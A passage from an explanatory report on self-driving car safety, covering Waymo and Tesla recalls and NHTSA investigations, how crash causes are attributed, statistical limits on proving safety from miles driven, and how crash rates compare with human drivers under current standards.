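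A single network would have had no separate feature to malfunction. But people also pass stopped school buses illegally, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often they do so before deciding on the recall. Developers training a network on human driving would have to keep recordings of these illegal passes out of the training data, as Tesla did with rolling stops.

### A flood that the car detected

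On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 64 kilometres per hour. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and drove on at reduced speed. The Washington Times (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away.

The perception system had detected the hazard, so the fault seems to lie in planning. The recall, which covered 3,791 cars, concerns only higher-speed roads. This suggests that the software was weighing the danger of stopping in fast traffic against that of the water, though Waymo has not confirmed it. The word "potentially" is also consistent with a perception problem. Cameras and lidar detect the water's surface much better than its depth, so the planner may have received an uncertain estimate of the depth.

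Waymo's immediate response was to narrow the operating conditions without changing either component. On the same day, it used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads that might flood. This is quick and easy to check, but it stops the service in places where a better planner could continue. NHTSA marked its acknowledgement of the recall "Remedy Not Supplied" and asked Waymo to describe the final remedy in an amended report. Waymo does not seem to have filed one.

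A hand-written rule could have stopped the car before any water of unknown depth, but it would also have stopped the car for many harmless puddles. Elluswamy uses this kind of trade-off to argue for learned planning. With either design, the car would have lacked crucial information about the water's depth.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones is less precise about which component failed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cars in Phoenix that did not recognise ramp closure signs in April 2026 and drove past them into construction zones. It also describes seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area that drove between cones into closed lanes on 18 May. Waymo attributes the May events to wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first explanation is a planning error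 and the second a perception error, and Waymo does not specify whether one or both occurred.

Waymo's new software improved recognition of the zones, ranked them above other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. All its driverless cars had the update by 29 June.

In late November, Waymo recalled its software again because its cars had entered closed freeway lanes. The recall covered 4,488 cars, the whole driverless fleet, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. A second recall on the same day concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed lanes and reports that the cars are staying off freeways until Waymo has a final remedy.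 According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, California's motor vehicle department had barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways a few days earlier. The department cited three cars that drove into construction zones near Burlingame and one that tried to get past a police car slowing the traffic.

Either the June repair was incomplete or the November events had a different cause, and the coverage of the second recall does not show which. In both cases, readable components and a written account of the defect did not lead to a lasting repair.

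The police signals are an example of the interface problem described earlier. Waymo's planner is not limited to an object list, so it could have received the information that an officer wanted the car to wait, but there is no public record of whether it did.

Several of these failures are also relevant to the assumption in Mobileye's proof that a car almost never fails when all its parts work. The flood and the school buses look like exceptions, since the car responded to the hazard and then made a bad decision. These two cases cannot show how common such failures are, because a recall does not cover perception errors that caused no trouble or went unnoticed.

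### Tesla and the red lights

NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla's FSD in October 2025. The opening document, *ODI Resume* (2025), covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars and 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries. The two most common violations were entering a junction on a red light and moving into an oncoming lane. In six crashes, a Tesla using FSD entered on red and collided with other vehicles. At least some of the Teslas had first come to a complete stop.

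A car that stops at a red light and then moves off before it turns green may have misread the light, or read it correctly and moved anyway. Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) reports that investigators suspected a fault in the decision to move. NHTSA's document opening the investigation contains no such conclusion, and the complaints it lists include cars that failed to detect or display the right signal, which would suggest that they misread the light.

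In December, NHTSA asked Tesla for the data that could decide between them. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) calls for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. It asks separately for:

- how the system classified the signals, signs and lane markings, and whether it was right
- whether that conflicted with the map data
- what movement the system planned
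- what the driver did with the steering, brake and accelerator.

These questions follow the chain of modules. Sina reports that Tesla received an extension to 23 February 2026 after arguing that it had about 8,313 records to review by hand. By early September, the number of reports had risen to about 80. The case was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of NHTSA's process, and there had been no recall.

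Some of these reports may not involve a version that drives with a single network, because the investigation covers all versions of FSD, including those before version 12. The opening document does not sort the reports by version, so nobody can use the total to judge end-to-end driving.

Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, so NHTSA concluded that the problem might be repeatable. NHTSA says Tesla has since "taken action" there. That could mean repairing the network with new training data, or working around it with a map correction or a rule for that junction.

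A second investigation, into FSD in glare, fog and dust, identifies the component more clearly. Sina reports that NHTSA faulted the software that should detect when the cameras cannot see properly, because it did not warn drivers in time. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it closes a case or seeks a recall, and the case now covers about 3.2 million cars. The nine crashes on record include one that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in November 2023, before FSD version 12. NHTSA judged that an update from June 2024 might have made a difference in only three of the nine.

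Changing how much of the driving is learned would not obviously have helped in those crashes. A network cannot recover what the cameras did not record, whether it is one of several networks or drives the car alone. Radar, which works in fog, might have helped more, and a better check on visibility would have given the driver more time.

### How attribution goes wrong

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, according to the Associated Press's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), found that the driver had engaged the software (FSD) but then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was travelling at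 more than 113 kilometres per hour on a street with a limit of 48.

FSD can be on without controlling the car's speed, and only the recorded pedal position showed whether it was in this crash. Counting every crash with FSD engaged as a failure of the network would wrongly blame the network for this one.

The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* then made the opposite mistake, reporting that the NTSB had found that the driver, not FSD, caused the crash. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Its report is subject to change, and all aspects of the crash remain under investigation. The report also does not establish what the software was doing with the steering as the car went straight on where the road ended. The driver's action makes a software fault a much less likely explanation, but the investigation has not yet ruled one out.

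Tesla built the software and was also the first to explain the data. Elluswamy gave the 100% figure on social media three days after the crash (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), more than three weeks before the NTSB published it. The NTSB's data supported Tesla's account in this case, but in most crashes no independent investigator publishes the pedal data, so the public gets it from the manufacturer or not at all.

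In Buena Vista, New Jersey, a Tesla ran a stop sign and killed an 82-year-old man. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports that Tesla's data show driver assistance was on, but the article's title gives the system as "Full Self-Driving/Autopilot", which are two different products. Until the record shows which one was on, the crash cannot be used as evidence for or against any particular network.

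### Finding the cause

Only the Tempe record follows one object through perception, prediction and braking second by second. That record was possible because Uber's system had modules with readable outputs, but it also exists because the crash killed someone, the NTSB investigated, and Uber handed over its data. Waymo's reports are the company's own summaries, which usually identify a behaviour and sometimes a component, but not the values passed between components.

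No public investigation has examined a crash of a single-network car in the same detail. The readable outputs of Tesla's network would help investigators only a little. If an output labels a traffic light red as the car moves off, that does not prove a planning error, because the part of the network that drives the car may not have used that output.

Engineers would have to run experiments on the recording:

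1. Replay the seconds before the car moved off, and confirm that the network makes the same decision.
2. Change one thing at a time. They might remove a green arrow for the next lane, keep the neighbouring cars still, or shorten the wait.
3. See which change keeps the car stationary.
4. Repeat the successful change at other junctions, to find out whether the network has learned a general shortcut or made one odd mistake.

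If the Tesla stays still when the neighbouring cars are held still, the network has probably learned to set off when others do. This diagnosis would be useful, and in one respect better than a line in a log, because it tests what caused the decision. But it takes longer, and it works only if the engineers think of the right change to make. Waymo's planner also receives learned features, so its engineers may need the same method for some failures.

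Legal responsibility also affects how much is public about a system's faults. Waymo is responsible for the driving and has filed recalls that describe the faults. With FSD, the person at the wheel is responsible, and part of NHTSA's investigation is whether that person had time to react. A modular Level 2 system could leave as little public information about its faults as FSD does.

Some investigations describe how the car drove without identifying a component that failed. NHTSA opened a case on Avride, Uber's robotaxi partner, after 16 crashes in four months in Dallas, and cited "excessive assertiveness and insufficient capability", according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026). The same article reports that a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is examining whether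 the car was cautious enough, given the school, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles. If every component worked as designed, the fault may lie in how much risk the designers accepted, which investigators could not determine from logs of module outputs.

### Repairing it

| Failure | First known event | First action | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, pedestrian | 18 March 2018 | Testing stopped after 1 day; new software on public roads after 9 months | Prediction, emergency braking, use of Volvo's brake system |
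| Waymo, towed truck | 11 December 2023 | Software after 9 days | Not disclosed |
| Waymo, school buses | 22 September 2025 | Software after 44 days | Priority between two goals |
| Waymo, flooded road | 20 April 2026 | Restrictions the same day | Operating conditions and maps |
| Waymo, construction zones | 11 April 2026 | Software after 66 days, with freeway restrictions before that | Recognition, priorities, speed, remote help |
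| Tesla, Joppa junction | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Waymo's fastest software repair dealt with one rare arrangement of vehicles. Its slowest dealt with construction zones, which vary far more, and did not end the problem. Repair time seems to depend at least as much on how narrow the fault is as on whether engineers can identify the component responsible.

Having a separate component made the school bus fault easier to repair. Engineers could change the order of two goals and test that change against stopped buses. The same repair in a single network would mean retraining it, which could introduce new faults elsewhere. Modular systems carry that risk too, since the school bus fault began with an update to one component.

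Tesla could answer part of the question by publishing how its software read the signal in one red-light crash on a recent version, what the software planned to do, and what change fixed the problem. The December request already covers all three.

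## How safety is shown for each kind of system

Recalls and crash investigations show how a car failed, but not how often cars of that design fail. Measuring the failure rate requires counting both failures and miles driven, and measuring the rate of deaths requires a very large number of miles.

### Miles without a death

Suppose a fleet drives *n* miles and nobody dies. If its true rate is *r* deaths per mile, the chance of such a clean record is about *e*^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so with 95% confidence

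*r* ≤ 3 / *n*

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, made this calculation using a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet needed to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it matched that rate. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which raises the requirement to 294 million miles, or about 465 million if one death occurs during the test.

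Passing this test shows only that the fleet is probably no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles two stronger claims would require. The table gives their figures, updated to the 2026 rate, and the time Waymo's fleet would need at 3.9 million driverless miles a week.

| What the fleet has to show | Miles at the 2016 report's rate | Miles at the 2026 rate | Time for Waymo's fleet |
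|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than people's, with no deaths in the test | 275 million | 294 million | 1.4 years |
| Its death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 9.4 billion | 46 years |
| Death rate 20% lower than people's (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 12 billion | 60 years |

Less severe crashes are more common, so a fleet needs fewer miles to show that it has a lower rate of them than human drivers. Waymo estimates that human-driven cars in the areas where it operates are in crashes causing serious injury or death 0.21 times per million miles. A fleet can show that it does better by driving 14 million miles without such a crash, a distance Waymo covers in less than four weeks.

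### What an update does to the evidence

These calculations assume that the failure rate stays constant during the test, but developers keep changing the software. Suppose Waymo released a new version every eight weeks. Each version would drive about 31 million miles. Even if no one died in those miles, they would show only that the version's death rate was below 9.6 per 100 million miles, which is more than nine times the human rate. No version would drive enough miles for deaths alone to show that it was as safe as human drivers.

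Waymo therefore pools the miles of all its versions. It argues that safety researchers do the same when they group several manufacturers' emergency braking systems together, and that recent versions count for more because the fleet has grown. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the fleet's effect so far, but it gives weaker evidence about future software. Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon researcher, says in Streetsblog's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) that a big software change can bring new problems, as Waymo's 2025 prediction update did with school buses.

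This problem affects every design, though engineers who replace one module can at least show that the others are the same code as before.

### Testing the parts and testing the whole

A system with a separate safety check offers a way to reduce the miles. Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous trajectory once in 10,000 hours, and the check lets one dangerous trajectory in 1,000 through. The rate at which the car carries out a dangerous plan is

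P(planner wrong) × P(check misses it, given that the planner is wrong) = 1/10,000 × 1/1,000

or once in 10 million hours, which is Mobileye's target. Testing the whole car to that level takes 30 million hours without a failure. Testing the planner alone takes 30,000 hours, and at an average of 20 miles per hour, Waymo's fleet drives that far in about a day.

The check is harder to test because, as with the camera and radar in Mobileye's proof, collecting enough real failures on the road would take as long as testing the whole car. Engineers therefore have to create dangerous plans, for example by altering good ones in simulation. If the check catches these artificial plans but misses 10% of the planner's real mistakes, the car carries out a dangerous plan once in 100,000 hours, a hundred times the rate estimated from the tests.

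When engineers update the planner but leave the check unchanged, they can retest the planner in a day and also keep the earlier results for the check, as long as the new planner makes similar mistakes. Tesla has described no such check for its network, so the public case for its safety has to rely on tests of the whole system.

### Simulation

Simulation lets developers test difficult situations without driving the uneventful miles between them. Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars once every 100,000 miles. If the car avoids a collision in 10,000 simulated variations, its failure rate in that situation is below 0.03% with 95% confidence, which means fewer than 0.3 such collisions per 100 million miles. Showing the same thing on the road would take a billion miles of driving.

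The result is reliable only if engineers know how often children run out, the variations match real ones, and the simulated car and child behave realistically. It also covers only the situations on the engineers' list. But engineers can rerun the tests on every new version of the system, which they cannot do with test miles on the road.

Waymo used this approach before it had much of a road record. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes tests of urgent situations in which another road user does something surprising. Waymo compared its software with a model of a driver who is unimpaired and already looking at the danger, a stricter standard than the average driver. It also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced each driver in turn with its software. The software avoided every crash when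 it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

The tests must be closed-loop, so what must be simulated depends on the car's design. A planner that works from an object list needs only simulated positions and speeds, but a network that takes in camera images needs realistic new images after every move. Any flaw in those images could make the test too easy or too hard.

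### The safety case

No single method is enough, so developers combine them in a safety case, a structured argument that the car is acceptably safe in its operating conditions, with evidence for each claim. For a driverless car, the top claim is usually the absence of unreasonable risk. Claims about particular hazards, such as pedestrians at night, support the top claim, and tests support each of them. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) distinguishes between criteria for the car's total risk, which developers can check only with data from the road, and criteria for individual scenarios, which they can test beforehand.

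Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes twelve criteria that Waymo applies before it releases a major software update, enters a new city or introduces a new vehicle. They cover performance where the car will drive, the handling of known risks, and monitoring to catch new ones. Waymo can then use crash data to check its predictions. Its own steering committee and safety board make the decision, so the process depends on how well the company judges itself. Waymo approved freeway driving through this process, and its cars later entered closed freeway lanes.

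Developers can make a safety case for any design, but the evidence will differ. In a modular system, they can make a separate claim about detecting pedestrians and test it. In a system built as a single network, a pedestrian detection score supports that claim only if the driving depends on the detection. Developers therefore have to rely more on simulated scenarios, limits on where the car drives, and road data.

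### Waymo's black-box argument

Waymo argues that a single network from camera pixels to steering commands is too opaque to trust:

1. In a single network, engineers find it hard to understand how the car reached a decision.
2. They therefore cannot predict or rule out some of its failures.
3. A driverless car has nobody on board to catch those failures.
4. Therefore a driverless service needs an independent check on the network's plans.

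The company calls the check "non-negotiable" for driverless operation at scale. Thirumalai told Axios that "pure end-to-end systems" missed Waymo's safety bar. This could mean that those systems crashed more in tests, or that Waymo could not prove that they would not crash more. The first would be evidence about how well single networks drive, while the second would only show how hard they are to test. Waymo has not published results that would show which explanation is right.

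Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants would favour its long head start and be harder for newer rivals to meet. The article includes no reply from Tesla or Wayve. Tesla's readable outputs and Wayve's safety map only partly answer premise 1, because neither company has shown that the car's plan must follow them.

Premise 2 is the weakest step in the argument. Engineers can measure how often a system fails without understanding why, just as driving examiners license people without knowing how their brains work. Examiners can use a short test because people tend to fail in familiar ways. A network needs a much longer test because it might drive perfectly at first and then fail in a way no person would. The argument therefore weakens as a fleet's driving record grows. It also applies in part to Waymo, because Waymo's planner uses learned features and its check is AI-based.

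### Waymo's record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | −82% |
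| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The Waymo figures come from the crash reports that NHTSA requires, and they include crashes that were other people's fault. The human figures come from police reports and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, for passenger vehicles on ordinary streets. Waymo adjusts the human figures to give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to have more crashes. It also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without the second adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

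The crash rates for a self-driving fleet and for human drivers both count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A fleet's record includes only its own car in a collision, so comparing it with the rate of one crash per 200 miles would make the fleet look twice as dangerous as it is.

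Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap, even though the fleet had only three serious crashes. Its long-run average over the same distance could plausibly be as high as about nine, which would still be 85% below the human figure.

Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of the comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. The rate of injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions was 96% lower than the human benchmark, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers.

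The improvement is smallest for rear-end crashes. In the newer data, Waymo's cars were in 88 rear-end crashes that caused an injury, against 169 expected. Waymo's cars are usually the ones hit. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied federal crash reports from all driverless operators and found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, the self-driving car hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times it was hit from behind. Human drivers hit the vehicle in front as often as they were hit from behind. Needless braking could cause some of the crashes in which self-driving cars are hit, but Jang found no sign of this in how the cars were moving at impact.

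### Independent checks and criticisms

The most independent test comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers. For *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS researchers read the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to the company's own result.

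The figures varied widely by city. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven little. Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, so its advantage there seems to be much larger in serious crashes than in minor ones.

Insurance claims show a similar result, which is not simply due to Waymo's cars being newer than most. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving by the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for recent human-driven models with modern driver assistance.

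Other criticisms remain:

- **Empty cars.** A car with nobody in it has nobody to injure. Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the difference in how often a crash causes an injury. It probably explains much less of the difference in crashes per mile, because airbags deploy in empty cars too and those crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did.
- **Missing police reports.** Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and lists it as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. Three more serious crashes would cut the reduction from 95% to about 90%.
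- **Which drivers.** The human figures include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so Waymo cannot compare its crash rate with theirs.
- **Which roads.** Quartz reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on mapped urban roads. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo's recent construction-zone failures happened, and the cities have little snow.

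Fewer crashes per mile may also not mean fewer crashes in a city. David Zipper, a journalist who writes about transport, told Streetsblog that robotaxis may lead people to travel more by car or to stop using public transport. Waymo's cars have 18% as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers, so the total number of injury crashes falls only if more than about 18% of Waymo's miles replace miles that people would have driven. The companies have published little about what their passengers would otherwise have done.

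### What Tesla's figures show

Tesla publishes much more data on supervised driving than on driverless driving. The Next Web reports Tesla's figure of 5.3 million miles per crash with FSD (Supervised), which Tesla calculated with a different method from NHTSA's. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman rejects an earlier claim of seven times fewer major collisions. One problem is that Tesla compared its cars with a US fleet in which the average car is more than 12 years old. Tesla also partly estimates its average for minor collisions, using the ratio of minor to major collisions among its own manually driven cars.

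Tesla's *Article 39*, written for its application for European approval, compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features, which avoids the problem of comparing newer cars with older ones. The rate of major collisions was 40% to 69% lower with FSD, depending on the type of road. But drivers choose when to turn FSD on and may use it on easier trips. They also correct its mistakes, so the figures measure the person and the software together. The same document reports 793,000 miles of engineering tests in eight European countries, with no collisions caused by FSD. At the airbag-crash rate of human drivers in Waymo's cities, people would average 1.3 such crashes over that distance and have none about 28% of the time.

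Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, argues that crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance grew faster than miles driven. It counts 414 airbag crashes off highways in the first nine months of 2026, up 186% on a year earlier. City driving also rose from 36% to 42% of FSD's miles, which could account for part of the increase in crashes.

Tesla's driverless record is short. In July 2026 Tesla reported more than 380,000 miles without a monitor and "zero notable incidents", according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026). At the human injury-crash rate for Austin in Waymo's data, drivers would average 1.2 injury crashes over that distance, and would have none about 29% of the time. Tesla's total has since passed a million miles, but is still much smaller than Waymo's.

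Fortune (2026) reported in February that Tesla's robotaxis crashed four times as often as people, by Tesla's own estimate of how often people crash. A monitor was on board for most of those miles. Robotaxi companies also have to report minor contacts that human drivers seldom report. When IIHS removed such contacts and other unsuitable records, only 22% of the public-road crashes it assessed remained. Tesla's crash figures, whether favourable or unfavourable, will not be reliable until someone filters its reports in the same way and matches them with the miles driven.

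### Why the records cannot compare designs

Even good data on both companies would not show whether one network is safer than a system with a separate check, because the companies differ in other ways. Waymo's cars have lidar, radar and HD maps, and Tesla's do not. The companies also drive in different places and have different arrangements for staff to help cars remotely. Any of these differences could explain a gap in crash rates. There is little to compare in the federal records, since 455 of the 456 crashes from 2021 to 2024 that meet Jang's strict definition of driverless operation involved Waymo.

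Waymo's safety record shows that a system with learned planning, several kinds of sensor, maps and a separate check can cause far fewer injuries than human drivers on city streets, though it doesn't show whether the car needs every one of these parts.

A fair test of two designs would use the same cars, sensors and streets, and keep the software fixed. If one design had Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, then by the standards of proof in Kalra and Paddock's third case, showing that the other had half that rate would take about 55 million miles each, or seven months of driving for Waymo's whole fleet. Showing that its rate was 20% lower would take about 415 million miles each, or four years. No company would freeze its software for that long, so small differences between designs will probably never show up in crash records.

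### Standards and rules

No major standard requires or forbids a single network. They differ in what they ask a developer to prove:

| Standard or rule | What it covers | What it means for a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Danger from faults in electronics and software | Engineers need requirements they can trace and test, which are hard to write for a network's internal values |
| ISO 21448 | Danger when nothing is broken, such as a camera blinded by glare | The developer estimates the remaining risk in known and unknown situations |
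| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in road vehicles | The developer justifies the training data, the tests and the monitoring after release |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | The developer argues that the whole product is safe, whatever its design |
| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping (Level 3) | The car passes set tests, whatever produces its behaviour |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles | The car poses no unreasonable risk in its operating conditions |

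ISO 26262 comes closest to favouring one design because it allows engineers to split a strict safety requirement between two independent components, each of which then has to meet a less strict one. A car with a separate emergency brake can use this rule, but a car driven by a single network has no second component to share the requirement.

ISO 21448 is more neutral because it starts from results. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the developer picks a benchmark, such as human drivers, uses it to set an acceptable rate of harm, and turns that rate into tests with a pass mark. If the acceptable rate is 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, one pass mark is 14 million miles without such a crash. A single network and a modular system would face the same test.

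A common criterion, "positive risk balance", requires the system to cause fewer injuries than human drivers. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* requires this at every level of injury severity, and excludes collisions caused by others that the system could not have prevented. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's record shows fewer injuries overall and fewer serious injuries and deaths combined, but it is too short to show fewer deaths alone.

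The UN and EU rules also use human driving as the baseline. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) notes that the EU rule ties the comparison to the car's operating conditions, while the UN rule does not. This matters because a car that drives only on motorways should be compared with people driving on motorways. A tester can check specific requirements, such as the UN rule's minimum following distance, from outside the car. For general requirements, *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) explains that the developer must also supply a convincing argument backed by numbers. Such an argument is easier to make for a system whose parts have defined jobs.

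The ISO and UL standards are voluntary in the United States. No federal agency approves a self-driving system's safety case before the car goes on sale or into service, and NHTSA mainly acts afterwards, through investigations and recalls. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, but not the number of miles driven. IIHS wants NHTSA to require both, and Waymo supports better reporting. However, Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that legislation on self-driving cars has stalled in Congress.
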